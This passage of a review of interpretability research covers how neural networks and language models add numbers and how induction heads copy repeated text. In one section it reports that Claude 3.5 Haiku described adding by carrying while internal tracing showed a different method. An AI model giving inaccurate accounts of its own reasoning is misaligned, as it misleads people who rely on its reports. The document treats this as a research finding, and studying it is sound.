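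For other groups, the natural counterparts of waves are the irreducible representations. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, give a reason to think that these are more than an analyst's preferred description. They proved that, for any finite group, training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation (together with its mirror image, where that is different). The theorem assumes that the neurons square their inputs, that the network trains on every possible pair, and that the logits are small enough for an approximation to hold. It also predicts two of the relations between weights that Wu and colleagues had found in ReLU networks. However, finding the right representations is not enough to identify the algorithm, since Chughtai and colleagues found them and still appear to have been wrong about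 what the neurons did with them.

Controls can show how much of the order comes from the reordering itself. One is to apply the reordering to a network before training. Doshi and colleagues did this and found the waves only after training. Another is to put a trained network's numbers in thousands of random orders and count how often a few frequencies stand out, which should almost never happen. Nguyen compared only the logarithm order and the ordinary one.

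Mallinar and colleagues tested the structure differently, by transforming the inputs with random matrices that had the striped pattern in logarithm order and no other structure. Networks trained on 17.5% of the possible pairs reached perfect accuracy within several hundred passes with these inputs, but had not reached it after 3,000 passes with ordinary inputs. The striped pattern is therefore enough to make the task easy, though this doesn't establish how a network uses the pattern once it has learned it.

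The evidence does not fully support Nguyen's name for the algorithm. The Clock, the Pizza and every later account of the addition networks include sparse frequencies and neurons tuned to one frequency each, so these features cannot show that this network carries out the Clock's multiplications.

The four frequencies suggest a good causal test. The logarithms of $c$ and $113-c$ differ by 56, which is a whole number of cycles for every even frequency. Frequencies 2, 8 and 56 therefore take the same values for both numbers, and only frequency 47 separates them. If the account is right, deleting frequency 47 from the logits should leave the network choosing between $c$ and $113-c$ roughly at random, with about 50% accuracy.

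## Addition in large language models

The networks that learned modular addition were trained only on that task, and its symmetry favoured solutions that use waves. Language models learn to predict ordinary text, where sums are rare and mostly do not wrap around, so their training does not obviously favour one method. The standard human algorithm for ordinary addition is to add column by column from the right and carry.

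Whether a model could use that algorithm depends partly on how it receives numbers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999. In the sum 36 + 59, it receives 36 as one token that doesn't show the digits 3 and 6, and it has to produce 95 as one token too. It could add in columns only if it had learned which digits each token stands for.

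### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied Llama 3.1 8B and two older open models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, Llama scored 98.0%, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%. Most of the detailed work was on GPT-J, which has simpler neurons.

They ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and looked for repeating patterns in the residual stream after the first layer. The patterns were strongest at periods of 2, 5 and 10, where the period $T$ is how far one counts before the pattern repeats. For numbers below 100, the vectors also moved steadily along a line as the numbers grew. A point that circles while it climbs traces a helix, so they modelled the vector for a number $a$ as a weighted sum of

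$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}\quad\text{and}\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T},\qquad T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100$$

They included the period of 100 partly because that wave was large and partly because people count in base 10.

The test of the helix model ran GPT-J on a sum such as 20 + 59, replaced the vector for 20 with the helix's version of 36, and measured how much the logit for 95 (36 + 59) rose. The table gives the average rise at the layer where each replacement worked best.

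| Replacement vector | Rise in logit |
|---|---|
| The real vector for the number | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles only, without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine directions of greatest variance | 6.13 |
| Ninth-degree polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix recovers about 86% of the effect of the real vector. It also worked on numbers left out of the fitting. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula can't fit just any data. These results are good evidence that GPT-J uses something like a helix for addition. The helix doesn't fully describe how the model represents numbers, because the nine directions of greatest variance did better on three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5.

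The repeating patterns alone would have shown very little. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at the same periods in every language model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number appears in training text. When they trained several networks on the same text, a simple probe could read a number's last digit fairly well from a transformer's embeddings. It did no better than chance on an LSTM, an older type of network, although the LSTM had a stronger peak at period 10. A peak at period 10 requires only that the average embeddings for different last digits differ. Individual numbers can still scatter so widely around those averages that the groups overlap.

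That objection does not apply to the replacement experiments, and Fu and colleagues themselves found that probes worked almost perfectly on transformers with up to 671 billion parameters. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) also compares numbers with random pieces of words, whose patterns were spread over many more frequencies.

### From the helix to the Clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that language models add using a form of the Clock, an algorithm they took from the work of Nanda and colleagues on small networks. Their version turns the helices for $a$ and $b$ into a helix for $a+b$. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the final position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into logits.

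At some layers, a nine-term helix for $a+b$ reproduced the state at the final position better than the 27 directions of greatest variance did. The team also fitted waves to the inputs of 4,587 influential neurons, about 1% of the total. Replacing the real inputs with the fitted ones preserved about 75% of the performance.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the trigonometric identities that would make this a Clock, but acknowledge that they could not isolate that computation. A model that represents numbers as helices will probably represent the sum as one too, whether it gets the sum by multiplying waves, averaging them or looking up the answer. Their evidence was also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, which they think probably uses a modified algorithm.

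GPT-J's mistakes can be used to test whether it carries when adding. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. Forgetting a carry makes an answer 10 too low, but this can only happen when the last digits add up to 10 or more. Such sums were not significantly more common among the answers that were 10 too low. This is evidence against column addition in GPT-J, but the test did not rule out a difference.

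A plausible reason for a model to use circles, even when addition does not wrap around, is that neighbouring numbers are far apart on a circle of ten. On a long line, they are so close together that small errors change the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors, with an $R^2$ of 0.997, and tried adding by position along it. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

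### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models and concluded that none of them used a single coherent algorithm. They overwrote components one at a time to find a circuit, without starting from a candidate algorithm, and then examined what the circuit's neurons did. In Llama 3 8B, their main model, the circuit accounted for 96% of performance.

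About 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough to do most of the arithmetic. For each of these neurons, the team plotted its activation for every pair of inputs and checked which answers it promoted. One neuron, for example, was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers, or to a first number within some range. Each rule, or heuristic, only slightly favours the right answer, but many apply to any given sum.

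A program assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. A neuron qualified if the inputs that activated it most overlapped enough with those the heuristic predicted. The team had defined the types by looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that this imposes human categories on the model. To judge the 91% properly, we would need to know how often unrelated neurons pass the same test.

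The ablations are better evidence. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the sums that heuristic applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and generally lowered accuracy less on other sums. For a particular sum, removing neurons from several heuristics that applied to it also lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not. In Pythia, the heuristics developed gradually from early in training, and Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method.

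These results show that many narrow detectors contribute to the answer, but they don't rule out an overall structure that organizes the detectors. The neurons in the permutation networks also looked like separate tests for cosets until Wu and colleagues found the symmetrical arrangement that connected them.

### Two paths to 95

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using units called features, only a few of which are active at once. They labelled the features by hand and mapped how the features influenced one another on this sum.

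In one path, features for "about 36" and "about 60" activated a feature for "the sum is about 92". Meanwhile, in the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for that combination, which works like an entry in an addition table. This in turn activated a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two paths favoured 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

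To add 36 and 59 in columns, a person gets 15 from 6 + 9, writes down the 5, and carries the 1 to get 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 tens. The model's method has no separate carry step because its rough estimate of the sum already includes the extra ten. That estimate needs to be accurate only to within about five.

The map describes the imitation network, and the largest version for this model had a reconstruction error of about 22%, so the researchers tested the map by changing features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer became 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the answer was 91.

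In a more convincing test, Claude had to predict the year in an academic citation for volume 36 of a journal. The journal's numbering implied a "year zero" of 1959, so the correct year was 1995. The same 6 + 9 feature was active, and replacing it with the 9 + 9 feature changed the prediction to 1998, as expected.

The table entries may owe something to the hardware. Before ReLU, a neuron that receives information about $a$ and $b$ separately computes a sum $f(a,b)=u(a)+v(b)$, so

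$$f(1,4)+f(2,3)=f(1,3)+f(2,4)$$

If the neuron is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its input is positive for both. Its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same total, so at least one of them must be positive too. No single neuron of this kind can therefore detect every sum of 5 without also responding to some sum of 4 or 6. Detecting only sums of 5 requires an intermediate step, such as a table of particular combinations. The features in the imitation network have the same limitation, so the analyst's tool could also encourage this structure.

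### The method the model describes

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced how it produced the 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before, with no sign of the carrying Claude had described.

They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a different process. That training doesn't require the explanation to describe the model's own computation. The model's account was partly right, since both methods look up 6 + 9. This was only one sum, and the imitation network could have missed part of the computation. Still, the example is a good reason not to count a model's description of its method as evidence for a match.

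The researchers did not report finding column addition, even though it is the most familiar algorithm for this task and Claude described it. This counts against the idea that researchers only find what they expect.

### Where the accounts agree

The helix, the heuristics and the parallel paths have more in common than their names suggest. This is how 36 + 59 looks on the helix's circles:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum | What this shows about the answer |
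|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | It is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | It ends in 0 or 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | It is somewhere near 95 |

The period of 10 gives the same information as Claude's last-digit path. The period of 100 would identify 95 exactly without noise, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on that circle, so in practice it is closer to a rough estimate. A neuron that responds to odd results fits both the first row and the description of a heuristic. The overlap is incomplete because Anthropic's researchers also found features for numbers that start with particular digits, and waves do not describe those features well.

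*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that these are different descriptions of the same mechanism. When asked questions such as what month comes six months after August, Llama 3.1 8B appeared to compute 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert 14 to February. It did this even though it represents the months on a circle, which would suggest a Clock that adds modulo 12.

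To check this, the researchers transplanted part of the model's internal state from a question about months into an ordinary sum. The model never answered with a month, and in over 60% of cases it gave the predicted total, such as 14, or that total plus 100.

Much of the addition happens in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Removing these neurons lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the others in the layer's MLP lowered it only to 86%. Each neuron responds with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 and writes to a circle with the same period. The neurons look like heuristics individually, but their combined outputs point to the position of the sum on each circle.

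Llama's neurons can also multiply two weighted sums, which is useful for the Clock algorithm. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, each weighted sum used only one input in about 17 of the 28 neurons. In ordinary addition, however, both weighted sums mixed the two inputs, so the study does not show that the model carries out the textbook multiplications.

Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire write in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* that they would not have found the mechanism without earlier work on waves. They also had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size to steer the model's answers, which makes that test less convincing. But their tests rejected the obvious guess, the modulo-12 Clock, so expectation did not determine the result.

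Other recent work supports the descriptions of individual neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports neurons for the last digit and the tens digit of a sum in a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant* (2026) starts from the heuristic neurons and compares sums written in symbols, words and code. Current evidence makes it reasonable to believe that several language models add with a mixture of periodic and rough-size information. It is less clear whether they share an algorithm. Feucht and colleagues caution that the mechanism they describe may not extend beyond Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model.

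### Something closer to carrying

Nikankin and colleagues warned that models might work differently if they receive each digit as a separate token. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied one such model, Qwen3-4B, as it added three ten-digit numbers and wrote the answer one digit at a time from the left. The model therefore needed the carry into each column before it had written any of the digits to the right.

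They propose that it estimates a continuous "carry potential". If $r_1$ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ the sum in the column after that, and so on, then

$$\Phi=\frac{r_1}{10}+\frac{r_2}{100}+\cdots$$

Rounding the potential $\Phi$ down gives the carry. For the tens column of 36 + 59, the potential is 15/10 = 1.5, so the carry is 1 and the digit is 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. For the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136, the potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1.

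The model's final-layer states formed a cluster for each output digit, with separate strands for carries of 0, 1 and 2. States with the same column sum shifted smoothly as the carry potential rose. If the model's estimate is slightly noisy, a potential of 0.99 can come out as 1.01, which crosses the threshold for a carry and makes the digit one too high. The errors did concentrate near such thresholds. A method that looked only a column or two ahead would also fail there, but its only errors would be missed carries, whereas Wen and colleagues describe errors in both directions.

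This is closer to column addition than anything in the other models, because it involves column sums and carries. But the carry comes from a single estimate that covers all the columns to the right, while a person passes it from one column to the next. The evidence for how the model computes the carry is weak, because it comes mostly from probes and maps of the final layer.

*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) starts from the human method, dividing five-digit addition into adding each pair of digits, making a carry and using it. It then applies this scheme to transformers trained on the task. The networks learned each digit of the answer separately, as the scheme would suggest, but a network that worked out each digit in some other way might do the same.

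How a model splits numbers into tokens also affects the waves. Fu and colleagues trained models from scratch on addition. When numbers were spread over several tokens, each token of the answer required addition modulo 1,000, and circles appeared. When every number fitted into one token, whether circles appeared depended on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

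## Induction heads and the copying of repeated text

Repetition is common in ordinary text, unlike sums. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, examined 41.7 billion tokens of training text and found that 31.7% of them completed a pair that had already appeared in the same passage, as "Dursleys" does when "the Dursleys" comes up a second time.

A simple rule for predicting repeated text is to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. After "A B … A", the rule predicts B. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues reported that small transformers learn a circuit that follows this rule, and they named the attention head that does the copying an induction head. Induction heads have become a standard example in the field, and Barez and colleagues use them for three case studies in their survey.

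### Two heads and five tokens

In the sequence A B C A B, the last token is B. The earlier B came just before C, so the rule predicts C. The circuit does this with two attention heads in different layers.

The earlier head is a previous-token head. At every position, it reads the preceding token and adds information about it to the residual stream. It writes this information along different directions from those that encode the position's own token, so later layers can distinguish a token that is B from one that follows B.

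| Position | Token | Note from the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | came after A |
| 3 | C | came after B |
| 4 | A | came after C |
| 5 | B | came after A |

The later one is the induction head. Any attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it could read from. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score that determines where the head reads. In an induction head, the query comes from the current token and the keys come from the notes. At position 5 the query represents B, and only the note at position 3 records B as the previous token, so the head reads from position 3. A separate set of weights then copies the token there, which raises the logit for C.

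A single ordinary head could not do this. In the first layer, the key at position 3 has information about C but none about the token before it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this reasoning by changing the architecture so that each key could blend with the one before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma k_j + (1-\sigma)\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets $\sigma$ somewhere between 0 and 1. If $\sigma$ is near 0, position 3 carries the key for B without help from another head, so one layer should be enough. With this change, one-layer models learned to use context much better, which they otherwise never did, and two-layer models learned to do so earlier in training than usual.

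GPT-2 seems to have a second way of following the rule. According to Olsson and colleagues, an earlier head reads from the current B back to the previous B and copies its position, 2. The induction head then moves that position forward by one and reads from position 3. Both circuits predict C, but they take different steps. Saying that a network has an induction head therefore specifies the rule it follows, but doesn't fully specify the algorithm.

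### What the circuit matches

Elhage's team discovered induction heads by measuring which second-layer heads used which first-layer heads, then looking more closely at the ones that did so more than chance would predict. They then named them by analogy with inductive reasoning, which infers that because B followed A before, it probably will again. Elhage told Quanta Magazine (2022) that such a head seems to be doing something "a little more like abstract reasoning, or implementing an algorithm".

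It is not obvious which human-designed algorithm induction heads match. Olsson and colleagues compare them to the nearest-neighbour method in statistics, which finds the most similar past case and predicts the same outcome. Prediction by partial matching, a data-compression method from the 1980s, is even closer. It predicts each symbol in a file from what followed the same few symbols earlier. Nobody seems to have looked for either method in a transformer, which makes it less likely that the researchers found the circuit because they expected it. But a rule that fits in one sentence was bound to resemble something people had already invented, so the resemblance should not surprise us much. It is harder to show that the network follows the rule and to work out how much of its behaviour the rule explains.

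### A sudden change in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 language models through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. To measure how much context improves a model's predictions, they compared its loss on the 50th token of a passage with its loss on the 500th. The loss on a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to that token. A gap of 0.4 therefore means that the model typically assigns the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, since $e^{0.4}\approx 1.5$.

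In models with at least two layers, the gap was under 0.15 early in training. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, it jumped to about 0.4 and then stayed there. Induction heads appeared during the same window, and the loss curve had a bump there. None of this happened in ordinary one-layer models.

The models' mistakes also changed. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got much better at finishing "The Dursleys" when it came up again, but worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". Getting worse there makes sense if the models had started to follow the copying rule, but not if they had simply become better at English.

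The team also removed attention heads one at a time from the smaller models. In the models without MLPs, almost all of the gap between the 50th and 500th tokens came from induction heads. Removing one of the other heads usually made the gap bigger. This is probably because a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge or by copying, and damaging the general knowledge leaves more for copying to contribute. A bigger gap therefore does not always mean a better model.

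Removing heads one by one was too expensive in the largest models, and the evidence there was mostly that things happened at the same time. The paper is unusually open about this. It grades its own evidence for two claims, one modest and one ambitious:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, no MLPs | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They account for some of the benefit from context | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
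| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The paper also describes the alternative its authors found most compelling. Larger models have room for other kinds of heads that work together across layers, and if those form in the same window, they could matter more than induction heads.

### Why training finds the circuit

If nearly a third of tokens complete a pair that has already appeared, a model can improve its predictions a lot by learning to copy. A common explanation for the circuit's sudden appearance is that neither head helps much without the other.

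Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked out the process for a very simple task. The network sees a list of items, each followed by its label, then sees one of the items again and has to give its label. The items and labels are new random vectors every time, so there is nothing to memorise.

Their simplified transformer has $28D^2$ weights, where $D$ is the length of the vectors, or 114,688 weights for $D = 64$. They used symmetry to prove that training can change only 19 independent quantities, however large $D$ is. Random vectors have no preferred direction, so rotating all the items leaves the training data the same on average, and the average update to the weights must have the same symmetry. The only square blocks of weights that stay the same under every rotation are multiples of the identity matrix, which scale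 a vector without turning it. A few blocks can also contain a fixed matrix that links each label's position to its item's. Training can therefore adjust only how strongly each comparison or copy counts.

In the experiments, only three of the 19 quantities became large. One makes each label read from the item before it, one makes the final item read from the label whose item matches, and one outputs that label. Together they form an induction head. When Muşat and colleagues froze the other 16 at zero, the circuit formed slightly faster. They also proved that, with those 16 frozen, the three emerge in a fixed order, and the total time this takes grows with the square of the context length.

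The theorem about the 19 quantities assumes that the weights start at zero and that each training step averages over all possible data. The network also keeps each layer's output in a separate slot instead of adding it to a shared stream. More importantly, looking up the label is the only way to do this task, while a language model can predict most words in other ways, so we can't infer from the result how much a large model will depend on copying. But given the result, we should expect to find roughly this circuit in a network made of attention heads that has to look things up in its context.

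### What a high induction score means

In large models, researchers usually identify induction heads with a score, because reading the weights is too hard. They give the model a list of random tokens twice in a row, such as A B C D E A B C D E. At the second A, a head that follows the rule should read from the first B. For a list of $N$ tokens, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses the score

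$$I=\text{the average of } a_{N+k,\,k+1} \text{ over } k=1,\ldots,N-1$$

where $a_{i,j}$ is the share of its attention that the head gives to position $j$ from position $i$. A head that always reads from the right place scores 1.

Olsson and colleagues tested heads on repeated random tokens because knowledge of language doesn't help to predict a random list, so a head that handles one must be using the repetition. One objection is that this test comes straight from the hypothesis, since an input containing only repetition will pick out heads that respond to repetition. But the test can fail, and ordinary one-layer models never develop heads that pass it. In eight small open models, the best heads scored between 0.869 and 0.978, while *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) puts the expected score for a random head at about 0.011. We can be very confident that heads with this attention pattern exist.

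We can be less confident about what those heads do the rest of the time, because the score measures where a head attends, not what it copies or how it behaves on normal text. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 on attention but only 0.20 on a separate test of copying. On normal text, it helped to translate between English, French and German.

Removing a high-scoring head is not enough to establish how important it is, either. *Reading Without a Reader* reports that removing the top induction head of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, lowered a copying measure by 1.41, while removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. The paper therefore claims only that induction circuits play a causal part in copying, not that attention matters more than the MLPs.

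### Testing the simple description

Researchers can also test whether the two-head explanation describes the steps correctly. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* sets out a strict way to do this. An explanation of a circuit implies that certain activations do not matter, so the researchers replace those activations with ones from an unrelated text and check whether the network still works.

In 2022, the company applied this to a two-layer model without MLPs that had two induction heads. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* covers only predictions made after tokens for which copying tends to be useful. The model's loss on those predictions was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received a completely different text. The researchers then restored only the information that the heads need according to one explanation, and measured how much of the 0.053 increase this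 reversed.

| What the induction heads could use | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Query from the current token only | 51% |
| Key from the previous-token head only | 79% |
| Copied value from the token only | 90% |
| All three restrictions together (the simple story) | 35% |
| Also the average effect of every first-layer head | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 76% |
| Also a correction for heads that read from copies of the current token | 86% |
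| Also special cases for quotation marks, "a", "to" and so on | 89% |

A score of 35% is poor for the textbook account of the best-understood circuit in language models. The three separate shortfalls roughly explain it, since $0.51\times0.79\times0.90\approx0.36$. The largest shortfall comes from the query. Several first-layer heads also read from the current token, or from earlier copies of it, and add their versions of it to the residual stream. The induction heads depend on those versions as well as the original.

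The later rows add a lot of detail to the same method. The heads still look for a place where something similar came before and copy what followed, but they compare a processed version of the token, use a few tokens instead of one, and make some exceptions. Adam Scherlis of Redwood had earlier found much the same in comments published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. In similar two-layer models, replacing a previous-token head's attention with a perfect version recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing the head. An idealised copying rule recovered about 65% for the induction head, and letting the rule match two tokens in a row added another 10%.

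So the match is good for a loose description but poor for a precise one. This did not surprise the people who had proposed the circuit, some of whom had guessed the results roughly right when Redwood asked them in advance. The mismatch matters more for readers who took the neat diagram as a complete account of even a tiny model.

In larger models, the previous-token head also does more than its name suggests. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, removed one from Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model from Alibaba. An induction head in the next layer could still mostly find the tokens that came after earlier copies of the current token, so the information it needed must also have come from somewhere else. But it could no longer choose the right token when there were several.

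### Learning from examples in a prompt

The discussion so far concerns only the narrow claim that some heads copy whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared. The broad claim is that these heads explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. For example, given the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a good model answers "Cairo".

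The copying rule gets this wrong because the last token is a colon, and earlier colons came before "Athens" and "Beijing". Olsson and colleagues knew this and proposed a looser rule for large models, in which the model finds something like A and predicts something like what followed it. Egypt is like Greece, so the answer should be Egypt's capital, just as Athens is Greece's. Their evidence that induction heads do this was a few examples, including the translation head and a head that sorted made-up phrases by their pattern. The phrase-sorting head gave about 65% of its attention to the right places.

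Their main measure also reflected this ability poorly. After the sudden change, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Large models are far better at learning from examples, so the measure is probably tracking something else.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, a rival explanation for in-context learning. A function-vector head produces a compact summary of the task, such as "give the capital". To find these heads, the researchers shuffled the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then inserted a head's average output from intact prompts and measured how much closer the model got to the right answer.

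The study compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. In seven models, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads did not overlap, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high as function-vector heads. If removing the top induction heads makes a model worse at a task, the damage might come from a few heads that do both jobs.

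To separate the effects of the two kinds of head, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and then did the opposite. They tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt performance about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads hurt it much more, and the difference grew with model size. Both teams called what they measured in-context learning, but Olsson and colleagues had used a different measure, on which induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models.

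This is strong evidence against the broad claim, but Yin and Steinhardt did not perfectly separate the two kinds of head. When they removed function-vector heads, they spared only those in the top 2% for induction. They would still have removed a head at the 95th percentile, so some of the damage may have come from losing heads that also copy.

Yin and Steinhardt's study left open whether models need induction heads to learn function-vector heads. In the seven Pythia models, which have public snapshots from throughout training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out with high induction scores, and no heads changed in the opposite direction. Performance on the tasks also began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared. They suggested that learning to copy might help models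 develop function-vector heads.

Şahin and colleagues tested this by reducing how much training rewarded copying. They used the same text as for an ordinary billion-parameter model, but ignored the model's predictions on the 31.7% of tokens that completed a repeated pair. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model could continue a repeated random list 93.7% of the time and the altered one only 13.3%. A third model, trained with the same number of randomly chosen tokens ignored, reached 93.5%, so having fewer tokens to learn from did not cause the drop.

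They then gave both main models 34 tasks like the one with capital cities. By the end of training, the ordinary model scored 20.6% on average and the altered one 19.5%. When the researchers left out examples that happened to share the right answer, the ordinary model fell to 15.1% and the altered one rose to 22.1%, so some of the ordinary model's success had come from copying an answer out of the examples. The two models also started to learn these tasks at about the same time, which is evidence against the idea that a sudden rise in copying has to come first.

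The altered model still had some induction heads, though they were fewer and weaker, so we cannot conclude that models need none. The main comparison used only one training run of each kind, although a larger pair of models showed similar trends. This is still the most direct evidence on the question, because the researchers changed what the model learned rather than only removing parts of it afterwards.

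### Other kinds of copying

The looser rule that Olsson and colleagues proposed may still be partly right. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) looked for heads that copy whole words, including those split into several tokens. Llama-2-7B, for example, splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that copies one token at a time should help predict only the next token, while a head that copies the whole word should also help predict the token after that. The team therefore scored each head by how much it raised the probability of that second token. As a control, they ran the same test on random tokens, where the biggest effects were at least three times smaller.

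The word-copying heads, which the paper calls concept induction heads, were mostly different from the ones that copy single tokens. They also read from the end of a word, where models tend to store its meaning. The team then removed each kind from Llama-2-7B:

| Task | Without token-copying heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Copying English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |
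| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Unaffected | Much worse |

Two other models behaved similarly, but the results for Pythia-6.9B were less clear. Without 32 of its token-copying heads, Llama-2-7B started to paraphrase. Asked to repeat a sentence, it kept the meaning but dropped a phrase and changed the word order. Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a shorter, equivalent expression.

Feucht and colleagues also moved the output of the concept heads from one prompt to another. If the first prompt asked for the Italian translation of the Spanish word for "child" and the second asked for a translation from Japanese to Chinese, the model wrote "child" in Chinese. Moving the output of function-vector heads instead changed the language and kept the word. This supports the idea that one set of heads carries the content and another carries the task. The separation is incomplete, since in both Llama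 models the highest-scoring concept head was also the highest-scoring function-vector head.

These results support the idea that models copy meanings as well as tokens, but not the idea that the same heads generally do both, which Olsson and colleagues had hoped to show.

Saanum and colleagues found that even heads that pass the standard test behave differently from one another. In a text that mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, the copying rule alone does not determine what should follow the next "San". They built random sequences with the same ambiguity, using blocks such as "b c a" and "c b a", where the token after "c" depends on the block. In three Qwen2.5 models, some induction heads in later layers learned to read from the correct block as the sequence went on. Others, in earlier layers, spread their attention over every token that had followed the current one earlier in the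 sequence.

Removing all the induction heads reduced the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models to chance on these sequences and made the 3-billion-parameter model much worse. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little or no difference, so induction heads are essential for more than exact repetition.

### How far the idea stretches

Defenders of the broad claim can point to other results. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi et al., 2026) studied a model that reads sentences aloud after seeing examples of text paired with speech. Removing its top induction heads eliminated its ability to learn from the examples. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile et al., 2026) compared ordinary transformers with ones that reuse layers, either by duplicating them during training or by running the same block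 more than once. The models that reuse layers depended more on induction heads, both for learning from examples and for predicting later tokens, although function-vector heads remained important.

Most of these findings fit a pattern in which induction heads matter a great deal when the answer is already in the prompt. This is true of the Qwen sequences and, in a sense, of the speech task, where the model is given the words to be spoken. The evidence for induction heads is much weaker when the model has to produce something new, like "Cairo". The work on models that reuse layers complicates this pattern, because it suggests that how much induction heads matter in each case depends on how a model is built. That is also a reason not to extrapolate from two-layer models to large ones.

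Olsson and colleagues could fairly reply that they never claimed much more. They defined in-context learning as getting better at predicting later tokens, and Yin and Steinhardt's results partly support them on that definition. They also rated their evidence for large models as medium in strength and mostly correlational. The stronger claim, that induction heads are the reason language models can learn from examples, comes in large part from later papers that repeated the conclusion without those ratings.

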